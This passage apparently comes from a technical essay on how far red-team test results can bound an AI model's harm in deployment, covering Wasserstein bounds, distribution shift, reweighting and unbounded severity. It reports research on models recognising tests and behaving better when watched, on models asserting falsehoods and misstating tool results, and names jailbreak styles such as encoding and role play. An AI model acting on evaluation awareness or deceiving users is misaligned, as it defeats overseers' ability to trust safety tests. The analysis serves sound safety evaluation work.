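The intrinsic dimension of a set of prompts is the number of directions in which their embeddings vary, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, if an embedding's 1,000 coordinates all depended on three underlying quantities, the embeddings would lie on a curved three-dimensional surface within the 1,000-dimensional space.

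Weed and Bach define intrinsic dimension by counting how many balls of diameter epsilon it takes to cover nearly all of the probability. Making the balls ten times smaller requires about ten times as many on a line and a hundred times as many on a surface. If the number of balls grows like epsilon^(−s) as epsilon shrinks, s is the dimension. They prove that the average W1 falls at least as fast as n^(−1/s) for any s above an upper version of this dimension, and no faster than n^(−1/s) for any s below a lower version. The two versions agree for smooth surfaces and many other regular shapes, so the rate for these depends on the intrinsic dimension and not on the length of the embedding.

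If a service's prompts have an intrinsic dimension of five, the table's row for five is the relevant one, even if the embedding has 1,000 coordinates. The required number of prompts then falls from an absurdly large figure to between tens of thousands and about a hundred million. This range is only a guide, because Fournier calculated his constants for a cube, and a curved surface can have different ones. If the intrinsic dimension were twenty, the method would still require too many prompts to be practical. Prompts can differ in subject, purpose, tone, language, length, technical detail and many other respects, so a claim that a general assistant's prompts have a low intrinsic dimension needs evidence.

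A developer can get a rough estimate of s from the nearest-neighbour distance between test prompts. Doubling the number of prompts multiplies that distance by about 2^(−1/s), so a fall of 13% suggests that s is about five, 7% suggests ten, and 3.4% suggests twenty. The estimate applies at the scale of the sample and may be too low for a much larger one.

#### Faster rates for small samples

Weed and Bach show that the distance can fall quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose all the prompts lie in m clusters of radius Δ, perhaps because users choose from m standard requests and change only small details. In the appendix to their paper, they explain the basic two-step argument. First, move probability between clusters until each has the right total. Then rearrange the probability inside each cluster, where nothing has to travel more than 2Δ. The first step moves half of the total mismatch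 between clusters, which averages at most ½√(m/n), over a distance of at most 1. So

average W1(Q, Q_n) ≤ ½√(m/n) + 2Δ

The dimension doesn't appear in this bound. With 20 clusters of radius 0.01, about 5,600 prompts bring the average distance down to 0.05, whether the embedding has ten coordinates or ten thousand. Adding more prompts reduces the bound's first term further, but reducing the second requires covering the inside of each cluster, where the full dimension applies. Weed and Bach's own theorem for clusters gives the bound 12√(m/n), which holds until n reaches m/(2Δ)², but its larger constant makes it less useful for choosing a sample size.

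The saving depends on having few clusters, and the number of clusters can grow with the dimension. If prompts varied in 20 independent yes-or-no features, and each combination formed a cluster, there would be about a million clusters. The same calculation would give about 290 million prompts.

Text is discrete, so there are finitely many prompts below any given length, and in principle the distance eventually falls as 1/√n. But this happens only once the sample includes most of the prompts that matter many times over, and there are far too many possible prompts for any test to be that large.

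Weed and Bach prove a similar result for prompts that lie close to a low-dimensional surface. The surface's dimension sets the rate at which the distance falls until the sample is large enough for the deviations from the surface to matter. However, their constant is about 54 when the surface has ten dimensions, so the bound is below the trivial value of 1 only when n exceeds about 2 × 10^17. The theorem explains why distances often fall faster in practice than the embedding's dimension would suggest, but a developer would do better to measure the distance with a second sample than to rely on the bound.

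### One harm function or all of them

This growth does not apply to estimating the harm rate that a developer usually wants to know. If the developer fixes the model and grader before drawing n prompts independently from P, the harm scores h(x) are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with expected value E_P[h]. Their average has a standard error of √(Var(h)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n). This does not depend on the dimension of x, because the calculation uses only the harm scores and not the positions of the prompts. The exact bounds for a simple count don't depend on dimension either, so 299,572 clean prompts are enough for the assistant's tolerance whether the prompts have an intrinsic dimension of two or two thousand.

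The Wasserstein bound with a radius of 0.5 required a distance of 0.000005 for the same tolerance. By the average-distance argument, reaching that distance on the unit cube takes more than 4 × 10^14 prompts in three dimensions and about 4 × 10^49 in ten.

The difference arises because the methods cover different functions. By the duality theorem, W1 is the largest error over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, including functions chosen after seeing the test prompts. One such function is the distance from x to the nearest test prompt. It is zero at every test prompt, so if harm followed this function, the test would measure an average harm of zero. For 3,000 prompts in the ten-dimensional cube, the true average would be at least 0.20.

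But if the developer fixes the harm function before drawing the prompts, its zeros can't depend on which prompts are drawn. If the average severity is 0.20, the chance that 3,000 independent prompts all score zero is at most 0.8^3000, which is less than 1 in 10^290. The Wasserstein bound has to allow for a function that averages 0.20 but scores zero on every sampled prompt, because the bound holds for every function at once.

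The price rises gradually with the number of functions. A count can cover a list of M harm functions by dividing delta by M, as long as the list is complete before the draw. These are the clean prompts needed to limit the harm rate to 0.1% at 95% confidence:

| Harm functions covered | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 20 | 5,989 |
| 1 million | about 16,800 |

Bounding harm for a million harm functions takes less than six times as many prompts as for one, because the number of functions, M, appears only inside a logarithm. The set of all Lipschitz functions is much larger. Dividing the ten-dimensional cube into cells with sides of 0.1 gives 10^10 cells. In each cell, a function can either stay at zero or rise with a slope of 1 to a peak of 0.05 in the middle. The choices are independent, so there are 2^(10^10) such functions, all with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Dividing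 delta by that number would multiply the required prompts by about 2.3 billion. The required number grows with the dimension because the logarithm of the number of functions is exponential in d.

Weed and Bach make the same comparison for numerical integration, which here means estimating an average from a few points. For a single function, other ways of choosing the points can eventually do better than random draws. But if the estimate has to hold for all Lipschitz functions, they show that for a wide class of distributions, no choice of points or weights makes the error shrink at a faster rate than random draws do.

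Developers rarely need such broad coverage to decide on one release. It would help most with a model that had learned its test prompts, but such learning can make L very large, as in the earlier example of the 30 refusals. The protection gained from the extra prompts needed in high dimensions therefore depends on an assumption about L that is likely to fail in the cases where it matters.

### Ways round the penalty

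Several alternatives to W1 have errors that fall as 1/√n in any dimension. They all achieve this rate by covering fewer harm functions or assuming more about the prompts.

#### Comparing prompts along lines

The sliced Wasserstein distance is the W1 distance between prompts projected onto a line, averaged over many directions. Each calculation is one-dimensional. For 3,000 prompts in the unit cube, Fournier's constant implies that the average distance along any one coordinate is at most 0.044, while the full distance in ten dimensions is at least 0.20.

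The duality bound for a given line holds for harm functions that change only along that line. For example, it applies if harm rises steadily with how technical a prompt is and one direction in the embedding captures that. It may not hold when harm depends on a combination of features, such as a dangerous subject, a request for exact quantities, and a stated wish to avoid detection. Two sets of prompts can be similar along each line and still differ substantially in how often these features occur together.

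#### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy replaces distance with a kernel, a measure of similarity k(x, y) that equals 1 when two prompts are identical and is usually near 0 when they are unrelated. It is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of the same function, over all functions built from the kernel with a norm of at most 1. The norm measures how large and how rough a function is. The squared discrepancy between Q and Q_n is at most 1/n on average, in any dimension, so with 3,000 prompts the typical discrepancy is at most about 0.018.

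To bound harm, the developer multiplies the discrepancy by the norm of h, which replaces L. The norm must be at least |h(x) − h(y)|/√(2 − 2k(x, y)) for every pair of prompts. If two prompts with a similarity of 0.99 have harm scores of 0 and 1, the norm is at least 7, and a norm of 7 allows an error of about 13 percentage points. The norm of a real model's harm function could be much larger, or infinite, and testing pairs of prompts gives only a lower bound on it. This method removes the dimension from the sampling error, but it relies on a smoothness assumption that may be even harder to check than L.

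#### Smaller robust balls

In Kuhn and colleagues' version of the robust approach, the Wasserstein ball around Q_n must be large enough to contain the true distribution. For 3,000 prompts in the ten-dimensional cube, this requires a radius of at least 0.20. A smaller ball can still give a valid limit for a particular harm function if the worst-case average inside the ball exceeds the true average.

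Suppose harm rises steadily from 0 to 1 along one coordinate. Moving every prompt up that coordinate by epsilon raises the average harm by epsilon, provided there is room. The sampling error for this one function is at most 0.022 at 95% confidence, so a ball of that radius is enough to cover the error, although its radius is only about a ninth of what is needed to contain Q. For this function, the radius can shrink as 1/√n.

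With the smaller ball, the guarantee no longer covers functions that depend on the sample. If harm equals the distance to the nearest test prompt, for example, the worst-case average harm within a radius of 0.022 is 0.022, while the true average is at least 0.20. The smaller ball also doesn't allow for any difference between Q and P, so a developer who wants protection against distribution shift has to enlarge it again.

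#### Projecting to a few dimensions

A developer could reduce each embedding to two or three coordinates and calculate W1 on those. The table's requirements for low dimensions would then apply, but prompts that differ only in the discarded coordinates would count as identical. A projection that kept the subject of a request and dropped its purpose would put a toxicology student's question and a poisoner's at the same point. If the poisoner's version became more common in deployment, harm would rise but the measured distance would not change.

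The projection works when the inputs have a provably simple structure. Kratsios, Livieri and Neuman (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Reasoning Probes on Looped Boolean Circuits*, study an artificial case in which a circuit of logical gates repeatedly feeds its output back into its input. A probe, a small model that examines another system's internal workings, observes N of the circuit's nodes and infers which operation each performs. They prove that the largest gap between the probe's error on those nodes and its error on the whole circuit shrinks as 1/√N, however large the circuit is. Their proof places the nodes along a single line so that a transformed version of the distances between them is largely preserved. This is possible because they know the full layout of the circuit, whereas nobody has a comparable map of the prompts people send to a general assistant.

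#### Smoothing the test distribution

Divol notes that if the density of the prompts is smooth to order s, roughly meaning it has s well-behaved derivatives, a developer can get a faster rate by spreading each test prompt's weight over a small region around it. The average distance from the smoothed distribution to the true one then falls as n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d)). In ten dimensions with s = 5, that improves the rate from n^(−0.1) to n^(−0.3).

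This is difficult to apply to harm because the bound now needs the average harm over the smoothed distribution. That average is much harder to find than the distance to the distribution, because nobody has tested most of the distribution's points, and many of them may be vectors that correspond to no text.

### Where the penalty remains

For a single harm function, the developer can use a count to bound the sampling error, which removes the sampling distance from the bound. But if the developer estimates the shift, W1(P, Q), from samples, the number of samples needed again grows with the dimension.

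Suppose P and Q are both uniform on the ten-dimensional cube, so there is no shift. By the convexity argument, two samples of 3,000 prompts are still at least 0.20 apart on average. A developer who used the measured distance as an upper limit on W1(P, Q) would add 0.20 × L to the harm bound, or 0.4 percentage points if L is 0.02. For the assistant in the running example, that is 400 times the tolerance. Comparing the measured distance with the distance between two samples from the same source can help detect a real shift, but it doesn't prove that an undetected shift is small.

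## What if the red-team prompts do not resemble real use?

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to every request written in a certain cipher and is harmless otherwise. If the developer's method produces such a request once in a million draws, a test of 3,000 prompts finds no harm 99.7% of the time, and the exact bound then correctly limits the harm rate under Q to 0.10%. If 90% of real users write in the cipher, the harm rate under P is 90%. The example is absurd, but the test result does not rule it out, which illustrates Kaur's argument that a clean result on Q alone puts no limit on harm under P.

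Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on OpenAI's hard prompts for both extremism and non-violent wrongdoing. In production, OpenAI's graders found 4.6 violations per 100,000 turns for extremism and 11.4 for non-violent wrongdoing. The extremism rate in production had risen to more than five times its level under GPT-5.2, but the test did not predict this increase because GPT-5.2 had also scored 0.0%.

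To say anything about P, the developer has to assume something that links it to Q. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) makes the same point about an app that a company tests on users in Hong Kong and releases in New York. A Lipschitz constant combined with a Wasserstein distance is one such link, but others don't require harm to change gradually.

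### Limiting how much likelier a prompt can become

Assume that no prompt is more than B times as likely in deployment as in the test, so P(x) ≤ B × Q(x) for every x. Since harm is never negative,

E_P[h] = sum of P(x)h(x) ≤ B × sum of Q(x)h(x) = B × E_Q[h]

After n clean prompts, the limit on deployment harm at 95% confidence is therefore about 3B/n. With B = 10, 3,000 clean prompts give a limit of 1%, and meeting the assistant's tolerance of 1 in 100,000 takes about 3 million clean prompts instead of 300,000. In the cipher example, B is at least 900,000, so 3,000 clean prompts give a limit of at least 900, which is useless because a harm rate can't exceed 1.

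The assumption limits only how much the test under-represents real prompts, so a test can contain attacks a thousand times as often as real traffic does without raising B. If the developer draws 10% of the test prompts from real use, B is at most 10, whatever the other 90% are. But adding those other prompts does not lower the limit on harm. In a test of 3,000 prompts, the 300 real ones alone would give the same 1% limit.

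Like the Kullback-Leibler divergence, B is infinite if users can send a prompt that Q never produces. In an example from Najafi and colleagues, people on a coast often photograph the sea but people in the mountains can't, so reweighting the mountain photographs will never produce a seascape.

#### Reweighting the test results

If the developer knows the ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) for each test prompt, and not just its maximum, the test results can be reweighted:

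E_P[h] = E_Q[w × h]

A harmful response to a prompt that is five times as common in deployment as in the test counts five times. This technique, called importance weighting, gives the right answer on average but loses precision. Suppose attacks make up 90% of a 3,000-prompt test and 1% of deployment, while ordinary requests make up 10% of the test and 99% of deployment. Each attack then has a weight of about 0.011 and each ordinary request a weight of 9.9. As long as harm is unrelated to the weights, the effective sample size is roughly

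(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

which is 306 here. Nearly all of the information comes from the 300 ordinary requests. After a clean result, the weights don't help at all. Every weighted score is zero, the largest possible score is 9.9, and the exact limit is 9.9 times 0.10%, or 0.99%, the same as from the formula with B.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee with an error term that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. The paper notes that capping large weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. When the estimate is of harm, this bias makes it too low, because capping reduces the influence of prompts that the test under-represents.

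The developer also has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to distinguish real prompts from test prompts and converting its odds into ratios. The classifier works from an embedding or some other numerical representation. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that any such representation leaves out part of the text. If the missing part is what makes a request dangerous, the weights may be badly wrong for the requests that matter most. The developer also can't use the largest estimated weight as B. A kind of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 real prompts will be absent from a sample of 3,000 about 74% of the time, so the classifier's training data would probably contain no examples of it.

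Estimating the weights requires a sample of real prompts, and a developer who has one can usually run the model on those prompts and count the harmful replies. Weighting is therefore worth the trouble mainly when nobody can score the replies to the real prompts.

#### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo and colleagues studied such a case in 2023. They wanted an upper limit on a chatbot's median toxicity on 38,961 prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, which people had written to provoke harmful replies. These prompts were unscored, but the researchers had 40,000 scored examples from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data, a broad collection of user queries.

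They first used about a tenth of the data to train a classifier, which gave a range for each weight. They then kept each scored example with a probability proportional to its estimated weight. If the largest weight is b, this leaves about n/b of the n examples, distributed roughly like the red-team prompts. Finally, they calculated a limit on the median toxicity of the remaining examples and raised it to allow for errors in the weights. The weights and the toxicity limit each had a 5% chance of error, so the guarantee holds with 90% confidence.

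| | Median toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Limit ignoring the shift | 0.00078 |
| Observed on red-team prompts | 0.00083 |
| Limit allowing for the shift | 0.01541 |

The limit that ignored the shift was slightly too low. The adjusted limit was high enough, but it was about 19 times the observed value. The median is also an easy case, because a median near zero means only that at least half the replies were almost free of toxicity. It doesn't limit how toxic the rest were. The experiment used general queries to set a limit for attacks. A developer with a clean red-team test needs to do the reverse, which would require a red-team set with enough ordinary requests to reweight.

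Later work is less encouraging about large shifts. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) set up systems to keep their average risk below 10% on one dataset, then used them on another, where the risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs. A version that adjusts itself as errors come in did no better, because the underlying risk on the new data was 40% to 84%, and a system could meet the target only by declining to answer almost everything. With more gradual shifts, such as news articles from later dates, the self-adjusting version cut failures from 15 in 25 to 1 in 25. But it learns from errors made after deployment, so it can't support a guarantee given before release. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) extends guarantees to shifts that the system's own updates cause, but again only if someone can quantify the shift.

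### Separating ordinary use from misuse

Developers often know more about the structure of P than about its density at each prompt. If a share u of conversations are attempts at misuse, then

harm rate = (1 − u) × (harm rate in ordinary use) + u × (harm rate in misuse)

Red-team prompts bound the misuse term efficiently. Suppose the share of conversations that are misuse, u, is 1 in 1,000. A developer who sampled real traffic at random would need about 299,000 conversations to find 299 misuse attempts, whereas a red team can write 299 directly. If all of them get harmless answers, the harm rate in misuse is below 1% at 95% confidence. Misuse then adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate, and this bound is low mainly because u is small.

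The red-team prompts provide no information about the ordinary term, and its factor of 1 − u is so close to 1 that it barely reduces the term. Ordinary harms can be frequent. Williams and colleagues tracked how often GPT-5.4 presented something as true when its own reasoning indicated otherwise, and found about 322 cases per 100,000 turns. It misstated or invented the results of its tools in another 207. Both happen without an attacker, and a set of requests for malware and weapons would not reveal them. The developer has to bound the ordinary term by testing n ordinary prompts, which gives a bound of about 3/n.

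The misuse term is proportional to u, the share of conversations that are attempts at misuse. If the true share is 1 in 100, the 299 clean prompts limit the term only to 1 in 10,000. The estimate of u also has sampling error. If reviewers find 10 attempts at misuse in 10,000 random conversations, the estimate is 0.1% but the 95% upper limit is 0.17%, and the developer has to set aside part of delta for the chance that the true share is above that limit.

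Reviewers will also miss attackers who disguise their purpose. The formula still holds if the developer samples ordinary use from all the conversations the reviewers passed, because a disguised attack then counts as ordinary use and can turn up in that sample. If the developer instead writes a set of innocent questions to represent ordinary use, disguised attacks are in neither sample.

Even with the split, the red team's attacks have to resemble real ones, or at least be no easier for the model to resist. The developer now has to bridge only the gap between red-team attacks and real attacks, which is smaller than the gap between red-team attacks and all traffic.

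### How far are attack suites from real queries?

Kaur measured that larger gap by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She calculated similarity in two ways, using weighted word frequencies and sentence embeddings. The attack prompts' similarity to one another was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embedding, while their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. The attack prompts were therefore 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to real queries.

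She also calculated sliced Wasserstein distances and maximum mean discrepancies. The sliced distances were 0.014 to 0.020 between the suites and the real queries, and 0.014 to 0.022 between one suite and another. These values can be small even when W1 is much larger, because a sliced distance averages the distances along many lines, most of which run almost at right angles to the gap between the two sets.

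The similarities give a rough lower limit on W1. If they are average cosine similarities between embeddings of length 1, the similarity of two sets equals the inner product of their average vectors. The attack prompts' average vector then has length √0.19, or 0.44, and the real queries' average vector has a component of only 0.055/0.44, or 0.13, in the same direction. W1 is at least the distance between the two averages, which is at least 0.44 − 0.13, or about 0.31. With an L of 2.2, the value implied by two close paraphrases with opposite outcomes, the Lipschitz bound would allow a harm rate of 68% or more after a clean result.

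LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly reflects ordinary use, so Kaur claims only that the suites don't represent ordinary traffic. They could still be close to real attacks, as their designers intended. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question, and she considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The distance between the suites is more worrying. Two good samples of the same population of attacks should be close together, but AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from everyday questions, so at least one of them is probably a poor guide to what attackers send.

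### Attackers who adapt after release

Even a perfect sample of current attacks would go out of date, because attackers choose prompts that work on the released model. Zollo and colleagues observe that an adversarial distribution "would not be adversarial if it was easily anticipated."

Suppose 10,000 of the assistant's 10 million monthly conversations are attempts at misuse, and there is a jailbreak that always works but nobody has found. It causes no harm until someone posts it online and 2% of those attempts use it. The assistant then gives 200 harmful replies a month, twice the developer's tolerance, although the model hasn't changed and the test was accurate for the prompts it sampled.

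None of the three links would have given much warning. The jailbreak went from almost never occurring to 2 in 100,000 conversations, so the ratio between its new and old probabilities has practically no upper bound. The misuse share stayed the same while the harm rate within misuse rose from 0 to 2%. Since embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, moving 2 in 100,000 prompts changes W1 by at most 0.00004, which is too small to detect with any realistic sample.

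Testing whole campaigns helps somewhat, because the experts search for weaknesses much as an attacker would. The resulting bound applies to that kind of search rather than to a fixed list of prompts. But the public can run far more campaigns than any developer, and once one succeeds, everyone can copy it. If each campaign had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent campaigns found a working attack.

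Kaur cites published attacks that rephrase a refused request in the past tense, translate it, encode it or turn it into role play. These show that attackers have many ways to adapt, but not how quickly harm rises after a release. The case for a large rise relies more on attackers' incentives than on measurement. Developers could measure the rise by comparing the harm rate in misuse from week to week after a launch.

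### Models that recognise a test

A prompt distance also misses behavioural error, such as a model behaving better when it recognises a test.

Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

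These scores may be too high or too low as a guide to behaviour, because the question could prompt a model to think about tests when it otherwise wouldn't, and a model could also answer dishonestly. However, measurements that don't involve asking the model also suggest that models can distinguish tests from deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could separate the two using a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment on six models and found an AUROC above 0.7 for all of them.

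Models also mention being tested without being asked about it. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and found them in 26.8% of scheming tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Reading the reasoning can miss cases, since Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always express this awareness. Safety training may increase it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo Research's work with OpenAI, the speaker says some of their alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness.

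#### Does recognition change behaviour?

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that suppress this awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the associated internal representations, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, while results on other evaluations changed little.

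Anthropic offered two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, in which case the published results are too favourable. Or treating a prompt as a possible test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would treat a real attacker's prompts the same way and the results would be about right.

A model that recognises test prompts could make a bound on harm far too low. Suppose it recognises a share r of them and is always harmless when it does, while its harm rate on other prompts is p. Its harm rate in the test is then (1 − r) × p, so n clean prompts limit p only to about 3/((1 − r) × n). If r is 1, no number of clean prompts can limit p. GPT-5.2 can identify 98.9% of evaluations. If it were always harmless on those, 3,000 clean prompts would give a limit of about 9% instead of 0.10%. That is a worst case,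 because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

### Testing on real conversations

Replaying real conversations with a new model, as Williams and colleagues did, brings the test prompts (Q) closer to real use (P) and removes many of the cues that a model could use to recognize a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the real ones.

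In that comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and it may notice the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. They compared models from different companies, though, and the effect may be smaller between two versions from the same company.

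Replay gave better forecasts than hard prompts. Across three GPT-5 releases, the production rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model worked about as well overall as replay. Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It was most useful when a rate had changed, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

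Williams and colleagues excluded some traffic from their sample: temporary chats, business and API customers, conversations with attachments, and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. A careful attacker has good reason to be in one of those groups. For conversations that can occur only in the excluded traffic, B is infinite, and a clean replay of any size gives no limit on the harm they cause. Traffic also changes over time. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts may explain some of this.

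Outside evaluators rarely have access to private traffic, but public data can be a reasonable substitute. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. That error is tolerable for common misbehaviour, but it is an average over categories the developer already tracks, so it doesn't guarantee similar accuracy for rare or new ones.

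Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. OpenAI uses a second model to simulate these systems' responses. A judge shown a real and a simulated coding session mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

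Developers can also turn failures in deployment into new tests. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then written adversarial evaluations based on those incidents. It reported that improvement on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. This approach keeps the red-team set closer to real failures, but a failure has to happen before developers can turn it into a test.

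Old conversations also can't contain requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them. If a new model can run a laboratory instrument and its predecessor couldn't, the old traffic will include few or no attempts to misuse one, however many conversations the developer replays.

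## Can any number of prompts bound harm whose severity has no ceiling?

Suppose the test prompts are independent draws from real use, so Q equals P, and the grader scores every response correctly. A count of harmful responses then bounds the harm rate, but expected harm also depends on how severe the worst responses are. The earlier bounds on average severity needed a known maximum score. Without a maximum, or some other assumption about extreme severity, no number of prompts can bound expected harm.

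### Rare events that a test misses

For any distribution of severity, replacing each response with probability eta by one of severity T/eta raises expected harm by about T, since eta × T/eta = T. A test of n prompts includes none of the replaced responses with probability (1 − eta)^n, and its results are then the same as without the change. For any n, a small enough eta brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1, while expected harm still rises by about T.

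For example, if T is 1 and eta is one in a million, the rare response has a severity of one million. A test of 10,000 prompts misses it 99% of the time. If one prompt in 1,000 also draws a response of severity 1, the average severity in the test will usually be about 0.001, while expected harm is about 1.001. The severe response would occur about ten times in the assistant's 10 million conversations a month.

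A test of 3 million prompts would have a 95% chance of including a response with a probability of one in a million and a severity of one million. It would have only a 0.3% chance of including a response with a probability of one in a billion and a severity of one billion, which adds just as much to expected harm. However large the test, a rarer and more severe response could add the same amount and would probably be missed.

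The same construction proves that no method of calculation can help. Let U be an upper limit on expected harm that the developer computes from the n scores, and suppose it is valid with confidence 1 − delta for every distribution of severity. After the change, expected harm is at least T, so U can fall below T at most a fraction delta of the time. But with probability (1 − eta)^n, the changed distribution gives the same scores as the original. For the original distribution, therefore,

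probability that U < T is at most delta/(1 − eta)^n

The left-hand side doesn't depend on eta, so letting eta shrink to zero leaves only delta on the right. This holds for every T, so U must be infinite with probability at least 1 − delta. At 95% confidence, a valid limit is therefore infinite in at least 95% of tests, even for a model that never causes harm.

The problem affects only upper limits. By Markov's inequality, the average of n non-negative scores exceeds 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time, so expected harm is at least a twentieth of the average score with 95% confidence. Without assuming anything about the tail, a developer can therefore show that expected harm is high but not that it is low. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies tests that assume only non-negative scores. It points out that classical one-sided bounds, including Hoeffding's, need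 a further assumption, such as a known range, a known limit on the variance or a condition on the tail.

### The theorem and its relatives

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the general result for any sufficiently rich family of distributions. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out several consequences. Even someone who knows that the mean is one of two values can't use a sample to tell reliably which it is. Deciding after each result whether to continue doesn't help, as long as the tester eventually stops. The data also can't provide an upper limit on the variance or on the largest possible value. A developer who wants to rule out extreme severity therefore needs information from outside the test.

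Having finitely many prompts below a given length doesn't help either. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), a paper on checking systems by simulation, uses the same rare-event construction for quantities with finitely many possible values. Sampling can't rule out an unseen event with an enormous value. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites the Bahadur-Savage theorem to explain why guarantees that hold for every distribution require bounded outcomes.

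Luo and Barber (2024) prove a similar result about procedures for training models in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*. Their tester can run the procedure any finite number of times, on any data, but can't inspect how it works. Suppose the tester wants to certify that the procedure's expected loss is below some threshold, and accepts a 5% chance of certifying a procedure whose expected loss isn't. If the loss has no maximum, the tester will certify even a perfect procedure at most 5% of the time. The proof gives a small probability to a data point that the tester will almost certainly never encounter. It then alters the procedure so that any model trained on that point has an enormous loss.

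That theorem covers training procedures rather than a single finished model. Luo and Barber consider a finished model easy to evaluate with enough held-out data. They are right if the loss has a maximum, but if severity is unlimited, the rare-event argument also applies to a single model.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical self-driving car company for which the harm of one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. A car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles then does more harm than good, and showing that it crashes less often takes at least 100 million miles of random testing. By the rule of three, 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without a crash. This number is finite only because the example assumes that an accident does a finite amount of harm.

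Experiments by Uesato and colleagues show that random testing can be impractical even in simulation. A simulated humanoid agent trained to stand fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester would need over 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, more than the agent had used in training. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

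### A cap on severity

If severity never exceeds B, the earlier bounds for scores between 0 and 1 apply once every score is divided by B, so n harmless responses limit expected harm to about 3B/n at 95% confidence. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, compared several such bounds and recommended the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas whenever the loss has a maximum. In one of their examples, on medical scans, the loss is 100 for the worst mistake, missing a stroke, and 0.1 for the mildest. After 3,000 cases without a mistake, the limit on expected loss is 0.10, about the same as the loss from making the mildest mistake in every case.

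A high cap on severity largely determines the upper limit on expected harm, whatever scores the test produces. With a cap of one million and 10,000 prompts, no valid method can reliably give a limit below about 300. A response of severity one million that occurs at a rate of 3 in 10,000 prompts would make expected harm 300 per prompt, and about 5% of tests would miss it.

Some deployments have a real cap on severity. Suppose an assistant can make payments, and the bank's software blocks any total above $1,000 per conversation, however badly the model behaves. To limit the expected loss to 1 cent per conversation, it is then enough to limit the harm rate to 1 in 100,000, which takes 299,572 clean prompts.

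A maximum on the grader's scale doesn't limit the harm itself. If the scale stops at 10, a reply that helps to kill one person and a reply that helps to kill a thousand may both score 10, so the developer can bound the average score but not the average number of deaths. A cap on deaths that covers every possible case would be about 8 billion, everyone alive. With that cap, the developer would need about 2.4 × 10^15 clean prompts to limit expected deaths to 1 per 100,000 conversations. The assistant would take 20 million years to receive that many prompts.

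Treating each conversation as a separate source of limited harm can also fail, because one cause can produce many harms, as when many users copy the same jailbreak.

### Combining a harm rate with a moment

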